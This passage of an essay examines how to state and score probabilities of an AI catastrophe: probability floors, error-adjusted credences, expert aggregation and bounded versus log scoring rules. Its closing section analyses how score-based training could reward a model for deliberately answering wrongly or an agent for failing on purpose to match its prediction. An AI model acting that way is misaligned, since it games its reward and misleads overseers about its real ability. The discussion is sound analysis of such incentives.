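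Choosing a wider range, such as 0.01% to 99.99%, doesn't avoid the problem. AGB points out that surviving a billion years means surviving a million periods of a thousand years each. Suppose a forecaster gives humanity a 99.99% chance, the highest this range allows, of surviving each period once it has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving them all is then about 4 in 10^44, far below the range's minimum of 0.01%. She therefore has to be more than 99.99% confident either that humanity will survive some of the later periods, if it reaches them, or that it won't last a billion years.

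### Complex systems and unprecedented disasters

A defender of the floor might accept all this for dice and calendars but still think the real world is too messy for tiny probabilities. The economy, politics and AI research interact in ways nobody fully understands, so perhaps any disaster in such a system should get a credence of at least 1%.

From the New World argues against a fixed minimum, objecting to the assumption that because some bad events have happened, far larger ones without precedent must have a chance of at least 1% or 5%. Probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. Twenty tosses of a fair coin all come up heads less than once in a million times, and forty do so less than once in a trillion. The post also mentions large random networks. Outside a narrow range of these networks, a route that visits every point exactly once either almost certainly exists or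 almost certainly doesn't.

This argument works against a general minimum, because complexity alone doesn't keep a probability above 1%. It does much less to show that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. Forty heads in a row are improbable because the tosses are independent. A commenter in AGB's discussion notes that humanity's extinction next year could also be described as a long series of events: Alice dies, Bob dies, and so on for everyone alive. Multiplying the chances of those deaths would give far too small a number, because a single cause could kill everyone. An AI system that escaped human control might be such a cause. The random networks are no more help, because their probabilities can go to 1 as well as to 0, and we would need to know which side of the threshold AI is on.

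The post's historical argument is more relevant. It claims that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence. This is some evidence that AI will too. But there have been only a few such revolutions, and none was an attempt to build machines that could do research, so they alone can't justify a credence of one in a million. Another reader of the post offers a different precedent, claiming that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other human species and exterminated them. That account is open to dispute, but the example shows how much the answer can depend on which past events one treats as similar.

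The post also discusses an objection from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, that people think about systems of any size with ordinary human minds, which make mistakes at ordinary rates. This gives a forecaster a reason to distrust a tiny credence, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum, because people make more mistakes on some subjects than on others.

### A short list or a very small floor

A defender can apply the floor to fewer questions. She might keep a floor of 1% for only ten questions, each asking whether a particular kind of disaster will kill a large share of humanity before 2100. The floor then lowers her total score by at most about 0.1 nats. Ten credences of 1% add up to only 10%, so they can be coherent even if the disasters are mutually exclusive.

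She can't apply the floor to the parts of a question as well as the whole. If she gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance, with the same risk every year, her credence for 2027 is about 0.014%, or one in 7,400. Somebody who put "an AI catastrophe in 2027" on the list instead would have to give that one year a 1% chance. Both need a reason for the period they chose, and the floor doesn't provide one.

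She also needs a rule for what goes on the list. Presumably AI catastrophe belongs there and the destruction of the world by a particle accelerator doesn't, because AI catastrophe is more plausible. But that is a judgement about probability, and the floor was meant to protect her from errors in such judgements. If an argument that seemed airtight convinced her that the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in a million, it would probably also convince her to take the question off the list. She could refuse to change the list whatever she learned, but then she would keep giving up expected score to guard against risks that she had good evidence to dismiss.

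The other way to defend the floor is to make it very small. A floor of one in a million lowers the forecaster's score by at most 0.001 nats over a thousand questions, and it still rules out an infinite penalty. But she loses most of the protection. If the right probability is 1%, she can still reason her way down to one in a million. A floor this low will hardly ever constrain someone who keeps one because people are overconfident about new technology.

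Even a small floor leads to the contradiction. Twenty coin tosses can produce 1,048,576 different sequences of heads and tails, so if each has a probability of at least one in a million, the total is more than 1. With a floor of one in a trillion, the same thing happens at forty tosses. Any fixed floor fails if there are enough tosses. Cromwell's rule avoids this problem because it lets the probabilities shrink as the number of outcomes grows.

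She can combine the two replies by keeping a short list of questions and giving each its own minimum, perhaps 0.1% for an AI catastrophe and one in a billion for the particle accelerator. This is more sensible than using one number for everything, but she needs a reason for each minimum. The obvious basis is how likely she is to be wrong about that subject.

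## Third answer: derive the lower bound from doubt about one's own reasoning

An argument that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million may contain a mistake. A forecaster can allow for this with a formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper about disasters that are very unlikely but would kill enormous numbers of people:

credence = (1 − r)a + rb.

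Here a is the probability of a catastrophe that the argument arrives at, r is the chance that the argument is flawed, and b is the probability of a catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose a is one in a million. The forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if she learned that it did, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. Her credence should then be 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.1%. This is about a thousand times a, and almost all of it comes from the second term. An argument for one in a trillion, or even for zero, would still leave her at about 0.1% unless it also gave her a reason to lower r or b. Since the first term can't be negative, her credence can't be less than r times b.

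This lower bound is part of her credence, not a safety margin added to it, so she can report the result honestly, as the first answer recommends. Reporting one in a million instead would lower her expected score by about 0.0059 nats. The bound also avoids the inconsistency of a fixed floor, because it gets smaller when she divides the question. If b is 2% for the whole period to 2100, she has to divide that 2% among the years.

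Ord and colleagues agree that doubt can either raise or lower a probability in general, but when a is one in a million, doubt will almost always raise it, because nearly any value of b is higher than a. The same formula lowers very high probabilities. If an argument for a 99.9% chance of catastrophe has the same r and b, her credence should be about 95%.

They also consider the possibility that their own reasoning is wrong. In the example above, a forecaster who was 90% sure she should accept the argument's number would still have a credence of about 0.01%, a hundred times that number.

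### How often careful arguments fail

To estimate r, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out reactions in one of the materials, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

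The paper also collects some error rates. One statistical model suggests that 0.1–1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose for about 1–2% of the drugs they administer. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

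None of these rates comes from arguments about AI. But those arguments rely on theory that is less well established than physics, and experiments can test few of their steps, so an r of 5% seems low, if anything.

Particle physics is a good test case because physicists have produced some extremely small probabilities. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, a group of physicists estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that it would create a particle able to convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. The physicists had in fact made a mistake, because they counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be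 here to observe anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had already been running for five years.

However, their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not overturn the conclusion. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula includes b as well as r.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a more extreme number, putting the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^(−40). Even if r and b were each one in a million, their product would be 10^(−12), which is 10^28 times as large. Mangano's number can't be anyone's credence, even if it is a correct calculation from known physics.

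A forecaster can lower r by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. With b still at 2%, her credence falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider worked this way. Several theories imply that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes that would have destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars.

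Independent arguments are harder to find for AI. Someone's five reasons for thinking a catastrophe very unlikely might all assume that people will notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. If that assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong, and b is 2%, five more reasons that rely on it can't bring their credence below 0.02%.

### Only the mean of her uncertainty counts

Suppose the forecaster has thought about all the ways she could be wrong and gives equal weight to four possible chances of catastrophe: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

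For a report of q, she averages the expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), over the four values of p. Because p only multiplies the two logarithms, the result is

m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q),

where m is the mean of the four values. This is the expected score of somebody who is sure that the chance is m, so her best report is m, however widely the values are spread.

The mean is 2.8%, but the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four values' product) is only 0.32%. Half of her weight is on 0.1% or less and half is on 1% or more, so the median lies between those two values, at 0.55% if she takes the midpoint.

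| Report | Expected score lost (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% (the highest value) | 0.039 |
| 2.8% (the mean) | 0 |
| 0.55% (the median) | 0.023 |
| 0.32% (the geometric mean) | 0.036 |

The best report is so high because the 10% possibility contributes nine tenths of the mean, not because the penalty is unlimited. The mean is also the best report under the Brier score and every other proper score, since they all weight the two outcomes by p and 1 − p. Replacing 0.01% with zero would hardly change the mean, but replacing 10% with 20% would raise it to 5.3%. She should therefore spend most of her time on whether the highest value deserves a quarter of the weight.

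### Should she report the higher end of her range?

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different answer in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster without a precise estimate should rationally choose the higher end of her range, because the log score penalizes underestimates of a rare event much more than overestimates. They list this among the reasons forecasts of AI catastrophe may be too high.

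This is true only in a weak sense. In the example, the best report, 2.8%, is higher than three of the four values but less than a third of the highest. Reporting 10% would give the forecaster a slightly worse expected score than reporting the geometric mean. The expected score already includes the penalty for underestimating.

A footnote to the essay is closer to the truth. It says that a proper score rewards the forecaster for reporting the mean of her range, and adds that the median might be closer to what people intuitively mean by her true belief. But the median makes a poor credence. A forecaster who is 60% sure that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and otherwise gives it a 10% chance, has a median of zero. If she reported zero, her expected penalty would be infinite. If she used it to set prices, she would give away tickets that pay $1 in a catastrophe, although she expects each one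 to cost her four cents.

The footnote does have a point about communication, because a politician who hears "2.8%" will probably not guess that the forecaster is 75% confident the chance is 1% or less.

Perhaps the forecaster can't put weights on the values at all. All she will say is that the chance lies somewhere between 0 and some upper limit P. She could then look for the report that minimizes her worst possible regret, which is a very cautious way to choose. For any report q, her regret is greatest when the right probability is at one end of the range:

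- If the right probability is 0, her regret is −ln(1 − q).
- If it is P, her regret is −P ln q − (1 − P) ln(1 − q) − H(P).

H(P) is the entropy in nats, −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P), which is the penalty that a forecaster with a credence of P expects when she reports it. As q rises from 0 towards P, the regret at the bottom of the range grows and the regret at the top shrinks, so the worst case is least bad when they are equal. Setting them equal and simplifying gives

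ln(q/(1 − q)) = −H(P)/P.

For a range of 0 to 1%, H(P)/P is 5.60, and the best report is about 0.37%. For a range of 0 to 12%, the best report is about 4.5%. Each is below the middle of its range. When P is small, the best report is close to P/e, or 37% of the upper limit.

With the range of 0 to 1%, this report limits her regret to 0.0037 nats, whereas her regret could be as high as 0.0101 if she reported 1%. The infinite penalty stops her from reporting zero, but reporting about a third of the upper limit removes most of the danger, and a higher report would increase her maximum regret.

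Risk aversion could still push her report above her credence, but it would do so even if she knew the chance exactly.

### Combining experts who disagree

The different numbers often come from different people. One common way to combine them is to average the probabilities. Another is to average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the first method gives 5.05% and the second gives 1.04%.

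Suppose a client pays a forecaster her log score, and she hires two experts, paying each half the log score that the expert's own forecast earns. If she averages their log-odds and reports 1.04%, she makes 0.043 nats whether or not the event happens. If she averages their probabilities and reports 5.05%, she makes 1.62 nats if it happens and only 0.0014 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, found that averaging log-odds always gives the largest guaranteed profit when payments use the log score, and that averaging probabilities does when they use the Brier score.

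This is consistent with the result that only the mean matters, because a report can guarantee a profit without being a good credence. If the forecaster thought one of the experts had the chance exactly right, and each was equally likely to be that expert, her credence would be 5.05%. She would then expect about twice as much profit from reporting 5.05% as from reporting 1.04%.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense when each expert knows something the others don't. Neyman gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed she checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed about 50%. Averaging their log-odds gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible. On real-world data, averaging log-odds usually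 does better.

Both averages can stay too close to the experts' starting credence. Suppose two experts both start with a credence of 1% in a catastrophe, and each then sees independent evidence that lowers it to 0.1%. Both methods give 0.1%, but someone who had seen all the evidence would be at about 0.01%. Forecasters correct for this by pushing the average further from the starting credence, which Neyman calls extremizing. How far they should push it depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and people who write about AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments.

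Averaging log-odds also has a serious problem with zeros. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so if one expert said 0%, the combined forecast would be 0% even if 99 others said 10%. This can easily happen with AI. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), published estimates run from 0%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. If one expert said exactly 0% and another exactly 100%, the average would be undefined.

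Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help much, because the answer depends heavily on the number chosen. If three forecasts are 50%, 50% and 99% and a fourth is 0.01%, averaging log-odds gives 24%. If the fourth is one in a million, the result is 9%, and if it is one in a billion, the result is 1.7%. The average of the probabilities is about 50% in every case.

These problems were central to a dispute over *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that the health economist Bates entered in a contest about the risks of AI. Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six steps might lead to a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. Averaging the answers for each step and multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one person's answer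 at random for each step and multiplying those answers. The average log-odds of these forecasts corresponded to a risk of only 1.6%.

The number is so low because it is the product of six probabilities. If one of them is small, the product is small whatever the others are, since none can exceed 100%.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if the 5,000 forecasts describe worlds we might be living in, our credence should be the average of their probabilities, which is about 9.7%. They were right. The essay's results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. That alone makes the overall probability at least 2.7%, so a credence of 1.6% is inconsistent with those results.

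Averaging log-odds is still defensible as a way to combine the opinions of 42 people, but the artificial forecasts mix one person's doubts about the first step with another's doubts about the fourth, so they are not opinions anyone held. Multiplying each person's own six answers and then averaging the log-odds gives about 2.3%. When Bates asked people for the overall risk directly, their answers averaged 23.2%. The two ways of asking the same people give results that differ tenfold, so the way the question is asked matters as well as the choice of average.

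To make the calculation possible at all, Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so the result depends on a fixed floor after all. (Bates noted the odd consequence that a person who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than one who answered 100%.)

Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the finding that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. This is compatible with a mean of 9.7%, and it may be more useful to someone deciding what to investigate. Further research would be more valuable if it could show whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world than if everyone agreed that the chance was exactly 9.7%. Until somebody does that research, the mean is still the number to report.

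### A minimum that shrinks

A forecaster who trusts neither her own arguments nor the experts could count the n opportunities that have passed without a catastrophe and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2).

This rule is another case of reporting the mean. Suppose she starts by giving equal weight to every possible chance from 0 to 1. After n opportunities without the event, the weight on a chance p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of such a run given that chance. The mean of the new distribution is 1/(n + 2), which never reaches zero but, unlike a fixed floor, keeps falling as n grows.

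If the event never happens, her total log penalty after n forecasts is ln(n + 1), whereas the total for a fixed 1% floor grows in proportion to n.

| Forecast after n non-events | Total penalty, 100 non-events (nats) | Total penalty, 10,000 non-events (nats) | Penalty if the event happens next, after 10,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% | 1.0 | 100.5 | 4.6 |
| 1/(n + 2) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
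| 1/(n + 100) | 0.7 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Laplace's rule does badly at first because it starts at 50%. The fixed floor's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule after about 644 non-events and is eleven times as large after 10,000. The last row shows a version that starts at 1%, which a forecaster gets by giving more weight to small chances at the outset. Its total loss is lower than the fixed floor's over any run of more than one non-event. If the event happens after 10,000 non-events, this version loses 4.6 nats more than the floor on that event, but its total loss up to then is about 96 nats lower.

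So a shrinking minimum is much better than a fixed one for routine, similar predictions. It is harder to use for AI catastrophe, because she has to decide what counts as an opportunity. If she counts the 70 years since researchers founded the field in 1956, Laplace's rule gives a catastrophe a 1.4% chance next year and a 51% chance by 2100. Counting months instead gives almost the same answer for 2100, so the choice of time unit matters far less than it does with a fixed minimum. But if she starts counting at the release of ChatGPT, about four years ago, the chance for next year is 17%. If she counts only years in which AI systems far more capable than people existed, n is zero and the rule gives 50%.

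Laplace warned against using the rule without knowing how things work. After applying it to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that someone who understood what causes the days and seasons should be far more confident. Applying the rule to extinction also raises the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument, because nobody would be left to count a year in which extinction happened.

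### Are r and b anything more than guesses?

The mixture formula needs no count of past catastrophes, but it needs values for r and b, and a sceptic can reasonably ask where they come from. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for the possibility that their model is wrong. But they say forecasters cannot use a model to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, so anyone who makes this allowance has to guess. People have also compared AI catastrophe to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

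Others who take the risk seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that every such estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty beyond ordinary risk. One is state-space uncertainty, which is roughly the worry that we haven't thought of all the possibilities. This is especially awkward for b, which has to cover mistakes the forecaster hasn't imagined.

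The objection is correct that r and b are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With r at 1% and b at 0.1%, a forecaster whose argument gives a probability of one in a million ends up at about one in 90,000. With r at 20% and b at 10%, she ends up at 2%. Somebody who wanted a particular answer could easily choose values that produce it.

But leaving r and b out also requires guesses, and worse ones. If she adopts the argument's number as her credence, she in effect assumes that r is zero or that b is no higher than a. Ord and colleagues add that even crude values are informative. Her credence can stay near one in a million only if the product of r and b is about one in a million or less. If r is 5%, b can't be more than about one in 50,000.

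*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the demand for objective probabilities by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching it had no large set of trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice and may be a mistake. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. The *Challenger* engineers also knew a great deal about rockets, whereas nobody has studied an AI that escaped human control and killed a large share of humanity.

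Most of the disagreement is about b, the probability that the forecaster would give to a catastrophe if she learned that her argument had failed but not how. This depends on everything else she believes about AI. If she puts b at one in 100,000, an r of 5% raises her credence only from one in a million to about 1.5 in a million. The formula can't show that she is wrong, but she has to defend being 99.999% sure that there will be no catastrophe even after the argument that convinced her has failed.

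## Scores with a limited penalty

The forecaster could ask for a different score instead of changing her credence or her report. The Brier score is the obvious choice because it also rewards honesty, but its penalty on a yes-or-no question is never more than 1 point.

### Selten's case for the Brier score

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log score was too sensitive to tiny probabilities, and in 1998 he argued for the Brier score, which he called the quadratic score. He objected, in words quoted by McCutcheon, that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that is merely extremely improbable.

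Selten called a score hypersensitive if reporting a forecast almost identical to the right one can still produce arbitrarily large regret. Suppose the right probability of a catastrophe is 1%. Any lower report is wrong by at most one percentage point, and its Brier regret never exceeds 0.0001. But the log regret reaches 1 nat at a report of about 10^(−46) and keeps growing as the report shrinks.

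Selten also argued that a score should have a fairness property he called neutrality. Suppose one theory puts the chance of an event at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and one of them is right. The regret of the wrong theory measures its distance from the truth, and Selten thought this distance should be the same whichever theory is wrong. The Brier score has this property, with a regret of 0.0001 either way, but the log score's regret depends on which theory is wrong. Selten proved that only the quadratic score satisfies neutrality together with three other axioms, all three of which the log score also satisfies. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had already shown in 1971 that no other proper score has symmetric regret on yes-or-no questions.

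Giving a probability of one in a million when the true chance is 1% is a different mistake from giving 1% when the true chance is one in a million, and a neutral score does not reflect the difference. Imagine many similar events, each with the same chance of happening. If that chance is 1%, the expected evidence against one in a million reaches 20 to 1 after about 36 events. If the chance is one in a million, the expected evidence against 1% takes about 298 events to reach 20 to 1, because each event that fails to happen favours the lower number only slightly. Log regret is the average rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong estimate, so it ought to be asymmetric.

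McCutcheon gives another argument against neutrality. One forecaster gives 50% to an event whose true chance is 25%, and another gives 25% to an unrelated event whose true chance is 50%. Their Brier regrets are equal, as neutrality requires. Suppose each forecaster also gives the true chance of the other's event, so neither makes a new mistake. If we then apply the Brier score to the four possible combinations of the two events, the second forecaster's regret is a quarter higher than the first's, whereas each forecaster's log regret is unchanged.

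### What the Brier score misses

Under the Brier score, mistaking a 1% chance of catastrophe for one in a million produces a regret of about 0.0001, about the same as saying 51% when the right probability is 50%. Under the log score, the first error produces about 410 times as much regret as the second.

The same thing happens to actual scores. Suppose a catastrophe occurs after the forecaster reported a probability of one in a million and her rival reported 1%. Her Brier penalty is only 0.02 larger than the rival's. She can make up that difference on three routine questions where she said 51%, the rival said 50%, and the event happened. Under the log score, she would need about 465 such questions.

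The Brier score limits the penalty by making the catastrophe question nearly irrelevant to the forecaster's total. This may suit a tournament organiser who wants to find good election forecasters, but it is a bad way to find out whose catastrophe forecasts to trust.

On routine questions, the choice of score usually matters much less. Bickel compared quadratic and log scores on a Stanford University exam in which students gave probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. Across 1,030 students over five years, the total quadratic and log scores ranked students in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.991. On single questions, the correlation fell as low as 0.906. With more than two answers, a student can give the right answer a higher probability than a classmate does and still get a lower quadratic score, which Bickel expects students to find unfair. Shuford,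 Albert and Massengill proved that the log score is the only proper score that always avoids this.

On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier and log scores rank forecasters the same way, but their rankings can differ when we combine questions. McCutcheon imagines one forecaster who gives a 1/2 chance of rain to both New York and Tokyo, and another who gives 1/3 to New York and 4/5 to Tokyo. It rains in both cities. If we add up their Brier scores for the two cities, the second forecaster does better, with 0.48 against 0.50 (lower is better). If we treat the four possible combinations of weather as one question, the first does better, with 0.75 against 0.84. The second forecaster has the better log score both times, because she gave rain in both cities a probability of 4/15 and the first gave it only 1/4.

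The difference between two experts' log scores also determines how far we should shift our trust from one to the other. The Bayesian rule for reweighting experts multiplies each expert's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Bickel points out that when there are more than two outcomes, no other proper score agrees with this rule. Suppose we trust two experts equally, one gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, the other gives it one in a million, and it happens. We should now trust the first 10,000 times as much as the second. Their log scores differ by 9.21 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000. We couldn't work out this ratio from the difference between their Brier scores, which is 0.02.

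Bickel also favors the log score because, in many situations, risk aversion distorts reports least under it. To compare the scores, he scales each so that a certain and correct forecast gets 1 and an even split gets 0. But for very rare events, risk aversion can distort reports less under the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster has the risk-averse utility function that Liu and Saona use, with θ equal to 1. If her credence is 1%, she reports about 13% under the scaled log score and 15% under the scaled Brier score. If her credence is one in a million, she reports 0.35% under the log score but only 0.0055% under the Brier score. This is an advantage of a limited penalty, because it gives a risk-averse forecaster less reason to overstate a very small credence.

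### Why a capped log score rewards reports of zero

Perhaps we could keep the log score but cap its penalty. Even Shuford, Albert and Massengill, whose theorem favours it, thought an unlimited penalty was unworkable and asked how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity.

Suppose a tournament sets the cap at 0.1%, so that it scores any lower probability as if it were 0.1%. Ye and colleagues show that this score is not proper. Let the forecaster's credence be δ, a number below 0.1%. If she reports δ, her expected score is

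δ ln 0.001 + (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

If she reports 0, it is

δ ln 0.001 + (1 − δ) ln 1.

The penalty for a catastrophe is the same whether the forecaster reports her credence δ or 0, but reporting 0 gives her a perfect score of ln 1 = 0 if no catastrophe occurs. Her expected gain from reporting 0 is −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which is positive and roughly equal to δ when δ is small. With a credence of 0.05%, she expects to gain about 0.0005 nats by claiming that a catastrophe is impossible.

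The cap also gives some forecasters with credences above it an incentive to report 0. Reporting 0 has a higher expected score than honestly reporting a credence p whenever p ln 0.001 is greater than p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which holds for any p up to about 0.27%, or e times the cap. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.2% expects to lose 0.0144 nats if she reports it and 0.0138 if she reports 0.

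These gains are at most about 0.001 nats per question, too small for many people to bother with. But they all come from shifting forecasts in the same direction, and a computer program trained to maximize its score might well learn to make that shift. For AI catastrophe, this is about the worst distortion a score could produce, because people who think the chance is one in 500 would tell the public that it is zero.

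### Limits on reports

Limiting the range of reports, as Metaculus does at 0.1% and 99.9%, works better than capping the penalty. The maximum penalty is the same, but a forecaster can't get a perfect score by entering 0. If her credence is below 0.1%, her best allowed report is 0.1%, which is also the closest to her credence.

| Credence | Best report, log score capped at 0.1% | Best report, log score with a 0.1% limit on reports | Best report, Brier score |
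|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| One in a million | 0 | 0.1% | One in a million |

An organiser can get the same effect by accepting any report and moving it to the nearest permitted value before scoring. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) does this with limits of one in a million and 999,999 in a million. A report of 0 is scored as one in a million whether or not the event happens, so it earns the same score as an honest report of one in a billion. The scoring rule is still proper, but not strictly proper, because all reports below the lower limit get the same score.

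A limit hides differences between credences below it. On Metaculus, forecasters with credences of one in 2,000 and one in a billion both enter 0.1%. The site's combined forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If forecasters who think an event less likely than 0.1% hold most of the weight, the combined forecast will be 0.1% whatever their credences are. Readers may mistake this for an estimate, when it only means "0.1% or less".

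How much this matters depends on where the limit is. BLF, a forecasting system that Ye and colleagues compared with their own, keeps its answers to yes-or-no questions between 5% and 95%. That may be sensible for software that makes frequent mistakes. But asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe, it would answer 5% whether its unrestricted estimate was 4% or one in a million, and most of the disagreement that concerns us here lies in that range.

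### Bounded scores that are more sensitive near zero

The Brier score isn't the only strictly proper score with a limited penalty. Raghu and colleagues use a family of scores with two adjustable numbers, α and β. If the right probability is p and the forecaster reports q, then raising q a little changes her expected penalty at the rate

(q − p) × q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1).

This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so an honest report is always best. The other two factors determine how much an error matters in each part of the scale, and therefore which decisions the score is most relevant to. When α and β are both 1, the score is the Brier score, apart from a factor of two. As both approach 0, it becomes the log score. The penalty has an upper limit whenever both are positive.

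Raghu and colleagues test the version with α = 2 and β = 4, which treats overestimates and underestimates differently. This version is a poor choice for rare catastrophes, because the factor q^(α−1) makes errors near zero count for even less than under the Brier score. A lower α makes these errors count for more. With α = ½ and β = 1, the penalty is 4/3 − 2√q + (2/3)q^(3/2) if the event happens and (2/3)q^(3/2) if it doesn't. The table compares the regret from reporting one in a million when 1% is right with the regret from reporting 51% when 50% is right.

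| Score | Largest penalty if the event happens | Regret from the error near zero, as a multiple of the regret from the error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | unlimited | 410 |
| α = ½, β = 1 | 1.33 | 19 |
| Brier score | 1 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 4 | 0.033 | 0.05 |

So a score can have a limited penalty and still be more sensitive to small probabilities than the Brier score. The score with α = ½ is a reasonable compromise for a tournament that includes a few questions on rare disasters. However, it barely distinguishes between extremely small probabilities. If the event happens, the penalty is 1.331 for a report of one in a million and 1.333 for a report of zero. Every bounded score has this problem because its penalties must level off as the report approaches zero.

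A score with a limited penalty can also favour overconfidence. The spherical score is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of her squared probabilities. It is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 1. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves that when two forecasts miss the right probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the more confident one gets the better expected spherical score, while the less confident one gets the better expected log score. If the right probability is 1%, the expected spherical score is slightly better for a report of 0 than for a report of 2%. This makes the spherical score a poor choice for anyone who worries that people dismiss catastrophes too easily.

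### Testing and training language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they want a model to state probabilities. Raghu and colleagues asked the model Gemma 4 31B to state, at each step of a task, how likely it was to eventually succeed. On 201 attempts at customer-service tasks, its answers clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%, far above its actual success rate. Rescaling the answers to fit that rate improved the average log score by 5.67 nats but hardly changed a standard measure of how well the answers separated successes from failures.

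The size of that improvement depends partly on the limit they chose. With reports limited to 999,999 in a million, a model that reports 100% and fails loses 13.8 nats, whereas it would have lost 6.9 with Metaculus' limit. When many reports are at the extremes, the average log score can depend as much on the limit as on the model, so there is good reason to also publish a bounded score, as Raghu and colleagues do.

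A bounded score is practical for training because every answer needs a finite score, and an uncapped log score has no worst value to assign to unusable answers. Ye and colleagues trained their forecasting model, AlphaBet, on the Brier score and used a log score capped at 0.1% only in a side experiment. When the model failed to give a usable forecast, they gave it the worst possible score, which was −2 on their version of the Brier score and −6.91 on the capped log score.

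A bounded score also helps when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. OpenForecaster, another training method that Ye and colleagues tested, rewards a model for being right and for stating an accurate confidence. Apart from penalties for badly formatted answers, a model that states a confidence of u gets 2 − (1 − u)² if its answer is right and −u² if it is wrong. If the model assigns its answer a probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected score is p + p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

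If log penalties replaced the squared errors in this reward, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer with a confidence of zero and receive a reward of 0. A sincere answer with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.10. The model would therefore score better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 31% chance of being right. A larger bonus for being right would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the expected log penalty shrinks more slowly than the chance of being right as that chance approaches zero.

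Raghu and colleagues warn that if an agent acts in the world and its only reward is a score for accurate predictions, training may change what it does as well as what it predicts. An agent that predicted failure and then failed on purpose would get a perfect score, whether or not the penalty was limited.

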